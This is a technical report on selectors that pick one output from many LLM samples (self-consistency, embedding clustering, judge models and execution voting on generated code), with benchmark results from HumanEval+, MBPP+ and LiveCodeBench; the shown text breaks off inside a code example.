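# Choosing among sampled model outputs: clustering by meaning, ranking by a judge model, and voting by running the code

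## The problem of picking one answer from many samples

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If it is given the same request twice, its answers will often differ, and sometimes one is right and the other wrong. It is therefore worth sampling many answers, say fifty, but the user needs only one. If there is an answer key, the user can check all fifty against it and keep a correct one. Otherwise, some other procedure, called a selector, has to choose. The N answers it chooses among, all sampled from a model for the same task, are called candidates.

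Some selectors group the candidates by meaning and take one from the largest group. Others use a second language model to judge the candidates. If the candidates are programs, a selector can also run them all and choose one that behaves as most of them do. Programming is the main testing ground for these methods because all three can be used there.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

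At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, draws one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls the draw. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a model generates code at temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token. As the temperature rises, it chooses less likely tokens more often, so two runs may differ in a variable's name or in the entire algorithm.

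Even temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers in practice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B and got 80 distinct completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The completions differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When the company's engineers kept that order constant, all 1,000 completions were identical.

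The variation is useful because a model that fails on one try may succeed on another. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's early Codex models on 164 small Python tasks. One model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the tasks with a single sample. Given 100 samples per task, it wrote at least one correct program for 77.5%. Picking out those correct programs would take an oracle, someone who has the official tests and can run them on every sample. Chen and colleagues pointed out that a programmer using autocomplete has no such tests and wants to see one suggestion. They instead chose the sample with the highest mean log-probability, roughly the one whose tokens the model rated most likely on average. This solved 44.5% of the tasks, a gain of about 7 percentage points over a single sample, compared with about 40 for an oracle.

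Jiang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits a repository over dozens of steps, is too expensive to run fifty times on one task, so what matters is whether a single attempt works. But several attempts with a cheap model can cost less than one attempt with an expensive model. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, compared models on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. Their count treats an issue as solved if any of the five attempts passes the repository's tests. A user without those tests can match the 29.62% only if a selector finds a working attempt whenever there is one.

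### Three measures of accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has $T$ tasks, a model produces $N$ candidates for each, and $c_t$ of the candidates for task $t$ are correct. Then

$$\text{mean@}N = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{c_t}{N}, \qquad \text{best@}N = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[c_t \geq 1].$$

The average share of correct candidates, mean@N, is also the expected score of a selector that picks at random. The share of tasks with at least one correct candidate, best@N, is the score of a selector that picks a correct candidate whenever one exists. An actual selector's score, pass@1, is the share of tasks on which the one candidate it picks is correct.

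Both bounds are special cases of an older formula. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, by drawing $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones and averaging $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ over tasks. With $k=1$ the expression reduces to $c/n$, so the average is mean@N. With $k=n$ it equals 1 whenever $c$ is at least 1, so the average is best@N. The term "pass@1" often causes confusion, because in a paper that involves no selector it usually means what this report calls mean@N.

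Suppose there are four tasks with ten candidates each, of which 9, 6, 1 and 0 are correct. Then mean@10 is 16 out of 40, or 40%, and best@10 is 75%. A selector that follows the majority would probably get the first two tasks right, for a pass@1 of 50%. It fails on the third task even though one candidate is correct, which is a selection failure. The fourth task is a generation failure because it has no correct candidate to select. The distinction in these terms comes from *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026). The share of generation failures is 100% minus best@N, and the share of selection failures is best@N minus pass@1.

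*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of sample can matter. It reports results for 64 programs per task sampled from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on version 6 of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems. A random pick was correct 30.8% of the time (mean@64), and at least one program was correct for 48.9% of the tasks (best@64), so a perfect selector would gain about 18 points over a random pick. Functional majority voting, which runs the programs and looks for agreement, reached 41.2%, achieving a little over half of that gain.

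Better selection has much less room to improve results when a strong model attempts easy tasks. Jiang, Yi and Zhu drew 50 programs per task from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on HumanEval+, a set of short Python functions. Generation failures came to 6.1% of tasks and selection failures to 1.8%.

No selector can pick a correct answer that is not in the pool, but a selector can do worse than a random pick. Chen and colleagues found that picking the sample with the highest total log-probability, rather than the highest mean, was sometimes slightly worse than picking at random. A random draw from the pool is also not always the user's best alternative, because sampling at a high temperature adds variety but lowers the quality of each sample. On MBPP+, another set of short Python tasks, Jiang, Yi and Zhu found that the loss in quality outweighed the benefit of variety. One temperature-0 answer per task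 from Gemini 3 Flash was right 95.2% of the time. With the model's thinking set to medium or high, selectors choosing among 50 answers sampled at temperature 0.8 were right only 91.0% to 92.3% of the time.

### Self-consistency

The best-known selector is a vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many such reasoning paths for the same question, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. If $a_i$ is the final answer of the $i$-th of $m$ samples, the winner is

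$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

In the paper's example, two of three reasoning paths reach $18 by different routes and the third goes wrong, so the vote picks $18. The method assumes that wrong answers tend to scatter, because there are many ways to go wrong, while different sound arguments reach the same answer. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The method needs no training and no second model.

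Drawing more samples eventually does little to improve the chosen answer. Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a harder set. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest gain from either majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting would not select a correct answer that appeared only three times in 10,000 samples. Some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, since only the final answer is checked, but the gap is far too wide for luck to explain all of it.

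The formula also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, because it counts answers for which $a_i = a$. This is simple for arithmetic, where Wang and colleagues extracted the number that followed the words "The answer is". They stated that the method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, but that it could in principle extend to open text, given a good measure of whether two answers agree.

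### Why matching text fails for code

Programs do not meet the condition. Here are two correct answers to the request "add up the even numbers in a list of integers":

```python
def sum_even(xs):
    return sum(x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0)

def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The two programs return the same result for every list of integers, but their text has little in common, so a vote by exact matching would put them in separate groups with one vote each. Changing one character in the short version, so that it tests `x % 2 == 1`, makes it add up the odd numbers instead. The changed program's text is almost identical to the original's, but for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 4 where the correct programs return 6.

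Jacopin (2026), in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code*, asked Mistral Medium 50 times at temperature 0 for a priority queue in Python. No two of the 50 programs had the same text, but all of them passed every test, so an exact-match vote would end in a fifty-way tie. Looser matching against a reference can also fail. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones on BLEU, a standard measure of how much wording two texts share.

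One could tidy the programs before comparing them. Jiang, Yi and Zhu parsed each candidate into a syntax tree, gave the variables uniform names, removed the documentation and counted identical trees as votes for the same answer. This still treats a loop and an equivalent one-line expression as different answers. On HumanEval+, in three set-ups with Gemini models, the method scored 95.7%, 94.5% and 90.9%. The best methods that ran the programs scored 1.8 to 3.1 points more. Taking the first candidate that parsed scored 97.0%, 96.3% and 90.9%, so voting on the tidied programs gained nothing on these tasks.

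### Three ways around exact matching

Clustering by meaning looks for similar answers instead of identical ones. An embedding model turns each candidate into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related content lie close together, and the selector looks for the area where candidates are most concentrated. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, group the embeddings into clusters and return the candidate nearest the centre of the largest one. Embedding voting skips the clusters and scores each candidate by its average similarity to the rest. Neither method runs the candidates, so both work on summaries and translations as well as code. However, similarity can mislead the selector. In the example above, the wrong program looks more like the first correct program than the second correct program does.

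A judge model is a language model that reads the candidates and chooses among them. In the simplest version, it sees all the candidates in one prompt and picks the most consistent, which stops working when they no longer fit in its context. At larger scale, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, first group thousands of programs by behavior, then run a tournament in which a judge compares representatives of the groups in pairs and each group's rank depends on its wins. Unlike a vote, a judge can in principle prefer a correct answer that only a few candidates share. But every comparison requires another model call, and the judge can be wrong.

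Execution voting runs every candidate on the same inputs and compares the results. The list of outputs, errors and timeouts that one program produces is its execution fingerprint, and programs with the same fingerprint form a behavioural cluster. The method needs inputs but no expected outputs, because it checks the candidates against one another. Both correct versions of `sum_even` return 6 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, so they count as agreeing even if their code differs. Generated programs can damage the machine that runs them, so the method needs a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code.

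### Two meanings of "semantic"

The literature uses "semantic" for both similarity of text and equality of behaviour, which can give opposite results for the same programs. Two papers even share the main title *Semantic Voting*, and both have a first author named Jiang. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced embedding voting, which never runs the outputs, to produce training data for translation and summarisation. SemanticVote, from Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), picks from the largest behavioural cluster and is more plainly called fingerprint clustering. When Launer and colleagues report results for "Semantic Voting" on code, they mean embedding voting.

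### The benchmarks

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ consist of short Python functions with many tests. The original HumanEval has 164 tasks that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand for Codex, with fewer than ten tests per task on average. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* that this was too few. In one task, ChatGPT had to return the sorted common elements of two lists. Its program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not keep the order, but it still passed all the original tests. HumanEval+ keeps the 164 tasks and raises the average to 764 tests. MBPP has 974 tasks for entry-level programmers with three tests each, according to the pretraining paper *daVinci-LLM* (2026). MBPP+ takes 378 tasks from a hand-checked subset and has about 35 times as many tests. Current models solve nearly all the tasks in both sets. A single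 temperature-0 answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro is right on 93.9% of HumanEval+ and 96.6% of MBPP+, so differences between selectors are bound to be small.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a harder benchmark that collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It records each problem's release date so that testers can limit themselves to problems published after a model's training data ends. A program must pass a set of unseen tests, about 17 per problem in the first release. The benchmark leaves out problems that accept several correct answers, so any two correct programs must give the same output, which suits execution voting unusually well.

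The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. The 2025 contest had six problems, each worth 100 points and divided into 2 to 12 subtasks. A contestant could submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep the best score on each subtask. A selector for the IOI therefore has to rank the programs rather than pick just one, and a correct program ranked fortieth can still earn full marks.

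## Voting by running the code

Execution voting borrows from differential testing, which software engineers have long used on compilers and database systems. They run several implementations of one specification on the same input and compare the results. If the results differ, the engineers know that at least one implementation has a bug, even if they don't know the right answer. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that programs sampled from one prompt fit this pattern, since each is an attempt at the same specification.

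Agreement is evidence of correctness only if wrong programs tend to disagree with one another. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoSPlay* that correct programs all produce the same outputs while wrong ones behave in many different ways, and that each extra random input makes a program less likely to match any particular wrong set of outputs by chance. The largest group should therefore be the correct one as the number of samples grows. Self-consistency relies on the same assumption, and both methods fail when many candidates share a mistake.

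### From samples to one program

The selector starts with N candidates and drops any that do not parse. It then needs K inputs, which can come from examples in the task, a language model or a fuzzer (a tool that generates inputs automatically). The choice of source matters a good deal. The selector runs every remaining candidate on every input in a sandbox, with a time limit, and records what happens.

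Results need to be recorded with care because two correct programs can return values that differ in trivial ways. One may add 0.1 and 0.2 to get 0.30000000000000004 while the other returns 0.3. Jiang, Yi and Zhu round floating-point numbers to six decimal places. For a crash, they record the type of error but not its message, which can change from run to run. They stop any run after five seconds. He and colleagues strip trailing spaces and make line endings uniform. If a program finishes normally, they also ignore any warnings it printed.

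Running 50 candidates on 50 inputs produces a table of 2,500 results for each task. The remaining step, aggregation, uses the table to choose one program.

### Rules for counting agreement

Let $o_{i,k}$ be the recorded result of program $c_i$ on input $x_k$. Fingerprint clustering returns a program from the largest behavioural cluster. Each program's score is the number of programs, itself included, whose results match its own on every input:

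$$V(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}].$$

The programs in a cluster behave the same on the inputs, so the selector needs another way to choose among them. Jiang, Yi and Zhu choose the shortest program.

MBR-Exec comes from Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*. MBR stands for minimum Bayes risk, a method from machine translation that picks the output with the lowest expected error when the model's other outputs serve as references. Shi and colleagues count an error whenever two programs differ on any input:

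$$L(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}[o_{i,k} \neq o_{j,k}].$$

If no program crashes, $L(c_i) = N - V(c_i)$, so the program with the lowest loss comes from the largest behavioural cluster. Shi and colleagues break ties by choosing the program the model gave the highest probability. They also tested a soft loss, which replaces the maximum with the share of inputs on which two programs differ.

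Functional majority voting, the rule of Launer and colleagues, adds up matches over every other program and every input:

$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[o_{i,k} = o_{j,k}].$$

A program earns partial credit for agreeing with another on some of the inputs. If no program crashes, the soft loss equals $(N-1) - S(c_i)/K$, so minimizing it selects the same program as maximizing $S(c_i)$.

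Weighted voting, as Jiang, Yi and Zhu describe it, groups programs by their outputs, like fingerprint clustering, but weights each program by the share of inputs on which it ran successfully. A group $G$ has the score

$$W(G) = \sum_{c_i \in G} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[c_i \text{ runs without error on } x_k].$$

Ten programs that each fail on a fifth of the inputs together count as eight votes.

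### An example where the rules disagree

Suppose five programs run on four inputs. Program A is correct, B and C each have a bug that shows on one input, and D and E are wrong in exactly the same way.

| Program | Outputs on the four inputs | Cluster size $V$ | Agreement score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 7, 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 2 | 4 |
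| E | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 2 | 4 |

Fingerprint clustering returns a wrong program because D and E form the largest behavioural cluster. MBR-Exec in its original form also returns one, because D differs from three programs and has a loss of 3, while A differs from all four others and has a loss of 4. Functional majority voting returns A, which matches B on three inputs and C on three, for a score of 6. B and C match each other on only two inputs and score 5 each. D and E match only each other, on four inputs, and score 4 each.

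He et al. combine clustering with partial agreement. They define the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, merge the closest programs step by step until two clusters remain, and return the most central program of the larger one. In this example, the method groups A, B and C together and D with E, then returns A.

This calculation doesn't depend on A being correct. If D and E had been the right programs, and A, B and C three versions of one misreading of the task, partial agreement would have picked a wrong program and exact clustering a right one. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024), which used an earlier form of the agreement score, gives a reason to expect the case in the table. Samples that include a correct program often include others that are partly correct in different ways. For example, one handles an edge case but fails in general,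 and another handles the edge cases but crashes on ordinary input. Each agrees with the correct program where it works, so the correct program can win even if few candidates match it exactly.

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, prove that partial agreement is also the steadier measurement. In the simplest case, two programs agree on a random test with probability $\mu$, and the selector runs $m$ tests. The share of tests on which they agree has mean $\mu$ and variance $\mu(1-\mu)/m$. The exact check returns 1 only if all $m$ tests agree, which has probability $\mu^m$. Menet and colleagues compare the two by signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean divided by the variance:

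$$\frac{m\mu}{1-\mu} \quad \text{for the share}, \qquad \frac{\mu^m}{1-\mu^m} \quad \text{for the exact check}.$$

With $\mu = 0.9$ and ten tests, the ratio for partial agreement is 90 and the other is about 0.54. The first is always at least $m^2$ times the second.

A steady estimate of how similar two programs are does not guarantee a better choice between them. Menet and colleagues also tested ten programs and ten generated test suites per task, recording only whether each test passed or failed. Partial credit generally improved their selection rules, but much of the visible gain was in rules that count how many tests a program passes. For GPT-OSS-120B on 143 quantum-programming tasks, partial credit raised the score of one such rule from 48.5% to 54.1%. MBR-Exec, which compares programs with one another, scored 47.7% in its exact form and 47.1% in its soft, partial-credit form, while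 a random pick scored 42.0%. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference between their two losses on MBPP either, though they had at most three inputs per task.

### Programs that crash

A crash on a valid input is a bug, but generated inputs are not always valid. For example, if a task asks for a function that averages a list of numbers and does not mention empty lists, one good program may raise a division error on an empty list while another returns 0. The selection method therefore needs a rule for interpreting crashes.

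Launer and colleagues discard any program that fails on at least one input. Shi and colleagues keep failing programs but treat each as different from every other program, including others that crash on the same input. Jiang, Yi and Zhu record the type of error as a result, so two programs that raise the same error agree. Their fingerprint clustering then prefers the largest cluster in which every run succeeded, and considers the other clusters only if there is none.

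*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) uses agreement as a training signal and penalizes crashes less. A program that crashes on an input gets no credit for that input and is left out of the count there, but it keeps its credit for other inputs. Each program's score is the share of inputs on which its output is the most common or ties for most common. In the example above, A scores 1, B and C score 0.75, and D and E score 0.5.

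Hu and colleagues treat a crash as missing evidence, so they count two programs as compatible if their outputs match on every input that both complete. Two programs that conflict with each other can both be compatible with a third. For example, a program that returns 1 on the first input and crashes on the second is compatible with one that returns 1 and 2 and with one that returns 1 and 3. Hu and colleagues therefore add a program to a cluster only if it is compatible with every member. They rank clusters by the number of actual matches rather than by size, because a program that crashes on nearly every input is compatible with almost any other. He and colleagues also compare two programs only on inputs that both complete, and assign the maximum distance if there are none.

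Another option is to separate rejected inputs from real failures. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) asks the model to write programs that raise a particular error when an input is invalid. Its comparison tolerates that error but counts other crashes and timeouts against a match. In the paper's tests, comparisons involving a failing program matched 19.1% of the time, against 32.6% for all comparisons, because programs that fail on some inputs also tend to produce mismatched outputs on others. This eases the worry that tolerating the error makes different programs appear equal.

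### How the rules compare

Jiang, Yi and Zhu compared fingerprint clustering, weighted voting and the soft form of MBR-Exec with all-or-nothing output voting, which discards every candidate that fails on any input, groups the rest by identical outputs and picks from the largest group. They tested three Gemini models at three thinking levels (settings for how much the model reasons before it answers) on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, for a total of 18 configurations. For each task, they sampled 50 candidates at temperature 0.8 and used a model to generate 50 inputs. The table gives pass@1, in per cent, at the low thinking level.

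| Benchmark and model | One answer at temperature 0 | First valid sample | All-or-nothing voting | Weighted voting | MBR-Exec (soft) | Fingerprint clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, 3.1 Pro | 93.9 | 97.0 | 75.0 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 98.8 |
| HumanEval+, 3 Flash | 95.7 | 96.3 | 64.6 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 95.7 |
| HumanEval+, 3.1 Flash Lite | 75.6 | 90.9 | 51.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| MBPP+, 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 96.8 | 77.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 97.4 |
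| MBPP+, 3 Flash | 95.2 | 95.5 | 59.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.2 |
| MBPP+, 3.1 Flash Lite | 91.3 | 91.0 | 39.4 | 91.5 | 91.3 | 90.7 |

In all 18 configurations, each of the three rules beat all-or-nothing voting by at least 18 points, and the best rule beat it by 19 to 52. These margins are large mainly because of the baseline's filter, which leaves no program to return if every candidate fails on at least one generated input. The baseline does far worse than a single sample, scoring between 43.9% and 77.4% on HumanEval+, while taking the first candidate that parsed scored over 90%. Voting on tidied syntax trees, which runs no code, also beat the baseline by 21 to 39 points in the three configurations where Jiang, Yi and Zhu tried both.

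Functional majority voting uses the same filter, but Launer and colleagues ran it on LiveCodeBench's own test inputs, where a crash is a bug. With generated inputs, it would probably need to penalize crashes less.

The gains over the first valid sample are small or absent. Depending on the configuration, the best of the three rules scored from 1.2 points below that sample to 2.4 points above it on HumanEval+, and from 1.4 points below to 0.6 above on MBPP+. The HumanEval+ comparison is also rough, because Jiang, Yi and Zhu reused one set of first samples per model at all three thinking levels. On MBPP+, a single answer at temperature 0 sometimes scored highest. This happened at medium and high thinking with both Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro. With 3.1 Pro, the single answer scored 96.6% and the three rules scored 95.0% to 95.8%.

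Jiang, Yi and Zhu resampled the tasks 10,000 times to test whether the differences between the three rules could be due to chance. They found no significant difference between fingerprint clustering and either alternative in any configuration. On HumanEval+, fingerprint clustering and weighted voting differed by a net total of one task in seven of the nine configurations, and by none in the other two.

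However, these benchmarks could hardly have shown a difference between the rules. On average, the candidates for a task formed only 1.2 to 1.5 behavioural clusters, and the largest cluster held 38 to 48 of the 50 candidates, so any sensible rule would pick the same behaviour. Selection failures averaged 1.5% to 2.7% of tasks, and a better rule could have recovered no more than that. Cases like the five-program example, where the correct behaviour is in the minority but has many near relatives, must have been rare.

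He and colleagues ran a test on harder problems, sampling 18 programs per task from GPT-4.1-nano on 511 LiveCodeBench problems. Returning the most central program of the whole pool, without clustering, solved 53.4%. Splitting the pool into two clusters first raised this to 54.4%, and using three, four or five clusters gave between 53.0% and 53.6%. The best and worst settings differed by only about seven tasks, and each was run once. The rule seems to matter little here too, though this evidence comes from a single weak model.

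### Thinking level

Letting the model think longer did not reliably help execution voting. On HumanEval+, as thinking went from low to high, fingerprint clustering fell from 98.8% to 97.0% with 3.1 Pro, and weighted voting fell from 96.3% to 94.5% with 3 Flash. Each drop amounts to three tasks. Jiang, Yi and Zhu suggest that more thinking makes the candidates more alike, which leaves fewer distinct behaviours to choose from.

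On MBPP+, the candidates seem to have got worse, which a selector cannot make up for. With 3 Flash, weighted voting fell from 95.0% at low thinking to 92.3% at medium, and the first valid sample fell slightly more, from 95.5% to 92.6%. With Flash Lite, weighted voting stayed between 91.5% and 92.1% at every thinking level.

Thinking had its largest effect on the all-or-nothing baseline, where 3 Flash's score rose from 64.6% to 76.2% on HumanEval+. Even this effect was inconsistent, since the same model's score fell from 59.5% to 52.9% on MBPP+.

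### How many samples to draw

Voting can help more on LiveCodeBench, where single samples fail more often. He and colleagues compared one sample with a vote among 18 on two sets of its problems. On the earlier set, voting raised GPT-4o-mini from 40.9% to 54.4% and GPT-5-nano from 88.5% to 91.2%. On the later set, it raised GPT-5-nano from 82.5% to 87.1%, but GPT-4.1-nano only from 44.6% to 46.1%. When they repeated the later experiment three times, each model's voting scores differed by at most 0.91 points.

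Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. With GPT-4.1-nano on the earlier set, He and colleagues measured 47.4% for one sample, 51.9% for four, 53.8% for eight and 54.4% for 18. Launer and colleagues found a similar pattern for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a weaker model, on version 6 of the benchmark. Functional majority voting passed 40% with 32 programs, so doubling to 64 added at most 1.2 points, well within the error of about 4 points either way.

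The curve flattens because a vote estimates which behaviour the model produces most often. If one behaviour is dominant, a handful of samples is usually enough to find it. More samples then only confirm that choice, whether it is right or wrong.

### The size of the majority

The amount of agreement in the vote also gives a rough measure of confidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) had four models each write one program for every HumanEval+ task and clustered the programs by their outputs. On 147 of the 164 tasks, all four programs behaved identically, and the chosen program was correct 95.2% of the time. On the other seven of those 147 tasks, all four models agreed on a wrong program. On the 17 tasks where the programs differed, the chosen program was correct 52.9% of the time. Overall, the vote scored 90.9%, while the best of the four models scored 93.3%, so a vote among unequal models can do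 worse than using the strongest one alone.

If the user would rather have no answer than a wrong one, the selector can refuse to answer when the largest cluster is too small. Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, set a threshold on the share of samples in that cluster. On LiveCodeBench this cut the error rate among returned answers from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold eliminated the errors, but the selector then answered only 15.6% of the prompts.

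### When outputs cannot be compared

Execution voting assumes that a correct program always gives the same output for the same input, but programs that use random numbers, the current time or several threads may not. Two runs of the same correct program can then produce different fingerprints, and He and colleagues note that their method may treat such a program as an outlier. Fixing the random seed in the sandbox might help in some cases, but Jiang, Yi and Zhu did not test this.

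Voting can also miss differences in side effects. A function that writes a report to disk and returns nothing has the same recorded output as a function that does nothing, unless the sandbox also compares the files. The same goes for a function that sorts a list in place, if the selector compares only return values. Some programs are also hard to run. He et al. had difficulty generating inputs such as open files, network connections and database cursors with their fuzzer. When the fuzzer cannot produce usable inputs, their method returns one of the candidates without a vote.

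Many tasks also have more than one right answer. Dai and colleagues discuss a contest problem that gives a string containing question marks and asks for letters to replace them, so that a second string appears in the result as a subsequence. For "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct. Suppose 30 of 50 candidates are correct but split into three groups of ten that fill in the spare letters differently, while 12 others share one bug. The largest behavioural cluster is then the buggy one. Counting partial agreement reduces this problem if enough of the inputs have only one valid answer, since the correct programs still match on those.

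Dai and colleagues counted 64 such problems among the 408 in CodeElo, a set of contest tasks, or 31 after leaving out those where only capitalization could vary. They suspect that most everyday requests are of this kind. A script to extract customers from a spreadsheet file might print them or save them, sorted or unsorted, and the user may not care which. To handle such cases, they have the model write a program that lists every valid answer for an input. They check this program against another that works backwards from answers to inputs, then test whether each candidate's output is on the list. If the full list would be too long, the program returns part of it and marks it incomplete, and an output missing from that part counts as inconclusive.

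## The test inputs that execution voting depends on

Execution voting needs test inputs but not their correct outputs, which are usually much harder to write. In one contest problem, a player repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a list and scores the difference between them, and the program must find the highest possible total. Anyone can write a valid list, such as 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, but finding its best total, 159, requires solving the problem, and the lists can hold 300,000 numbers. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* and argue that writing a complete test, with its correct output, is often as hard as the task itself.

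### Asking for the outputs too

Earlier methods asked the model to write both the input and the expected output of each test. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave the model a function's header and the word `assert`, so that it would continue with checks such as `assert square(3) == 9`. The method drew 100 samples per task and kept up to five checks from each. It then grouped the candidate programs that passed exactly the same tests and scored each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they passed. Two programs that pass the same three tests score 6, more than the 4 scored by a lone program that passes four tests.

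With code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model tested, CodeT solved 65.8% of HumanEval problems, compared with 47.0% for a randomly picked sample. On the competition-level problems in APPS, a set collected from coding websites, CodeT raised the share solved only from 1.8% to 2.2%.

CodeT assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples, but a model that misreads the task may write a wrong program and a wrong test that agree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a test "toxic" if some candidate passes it and the reference solution fails it. Weaker models wrote more toxic tests and generally gained less from the method. Replacing the tests of InCoder-6B, a small open model, with tests from code-davinci-002 raised its MBPP score from 34.4% to 50.3%.

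Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, pick the program that passes the most generated tests, regardless of agreement between candidates. They found that on HumanEval+, a single test from Llama3.1-70B rejected a correct program 34.5% of the time, and one from the smaller Llama3.1-8B did so 46.1%.

CodeRM-8B is a small model trained to write better tests with less compute. To produce its training data, Llama3.1-70B wrote tests for problems with known solutions and used error messages to repair the faulty ones. Tests that let wrong programs through were discarded, and Llama3.1-8B was trained on the rest. A single CodeRM-8B test still rejected a correct program 38.6% of the time. Combining 100 tests cut this to 22.7%, but the combination wrongly accepted 16.5% of incorrect programs.

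Selecting with these tests raised Llama3-8B's score from 53.6% to 72.0% on HumanEval+, but only from 12.0% to 15.2% on LiveCodeBench. Extra tests helped most on hard problems, so Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict difficulty and gave harder problems more of the testing budget. With the total budget fixed, this added at most about half a percentage point.

Expected outputs still help. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ran their candidates on the same test inputs, ignored the expected outputs and picked from the largest group whose results matched. With code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, this scored 55.1%, more than ten points below CodeT. HumanEval tasks are short enough that the model can work out many of the expected outputs.

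### Keeping the inputs and discarding the answers

A test with a wrong answer can still contain a good input. The check `assert sum_even([2, 5]) == 7` is wrong, but the input `[2, 5]` separates a program that adds the even numbers from one that adds the odd numbers. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*. They found that only 33.3% to 48.9% of the tests that five code models wrote for HumanEval were semantically correct.

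Their method, DS3, extracts the arguments from each generated test, drops duplicates and arguments that do not fit the function's signature, and discards the expected output. It then measures $p_{ij}$, the share of inputs on which programs $i$ and $j$ both run and return the same result. Each program's vote also carries a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, which rises with its rating from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style, and falls with the number of branches in the code. The final score is

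$$s^*_i = \sum_j p_{ij}\, s_j.$$

With 200 candidates per task from GPT-3.5-Turbo, DS3 solved 81.7% of HumanEval. Without the quality weights it solved 79.9%, which is three fewer tasks. CodeT, which also uses the expected outputs, solved 78.0% with the same candidates and tests, so discarding those outputs did not lower the score here.

Different scoring methods may explain some of the apparent contradiction between this result and the ten-point loss in the CodeT experiment. DS3 gives partial credit, whereas the CodeT experiment grouped programs only if they matched on every input, so one bad input could break up a group.

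### Blind spots

If no input separates two programs, the selector treats them as the same. Jiang, Yi and Zhu describe two `divisors` functions, one with an off-by-one error, that agree on 1, 2 and 3 and differ on 6. The loop bounds they print would already give different lists for 1, but this function shows the effect:

```python
from math import isqrt

def divisors(n):
    found = {1, n}
    for d in range(2, isqrt(n) + 1):
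        if n % d == 0:
            found |= {d, n // d}
    return sorted(found)
```

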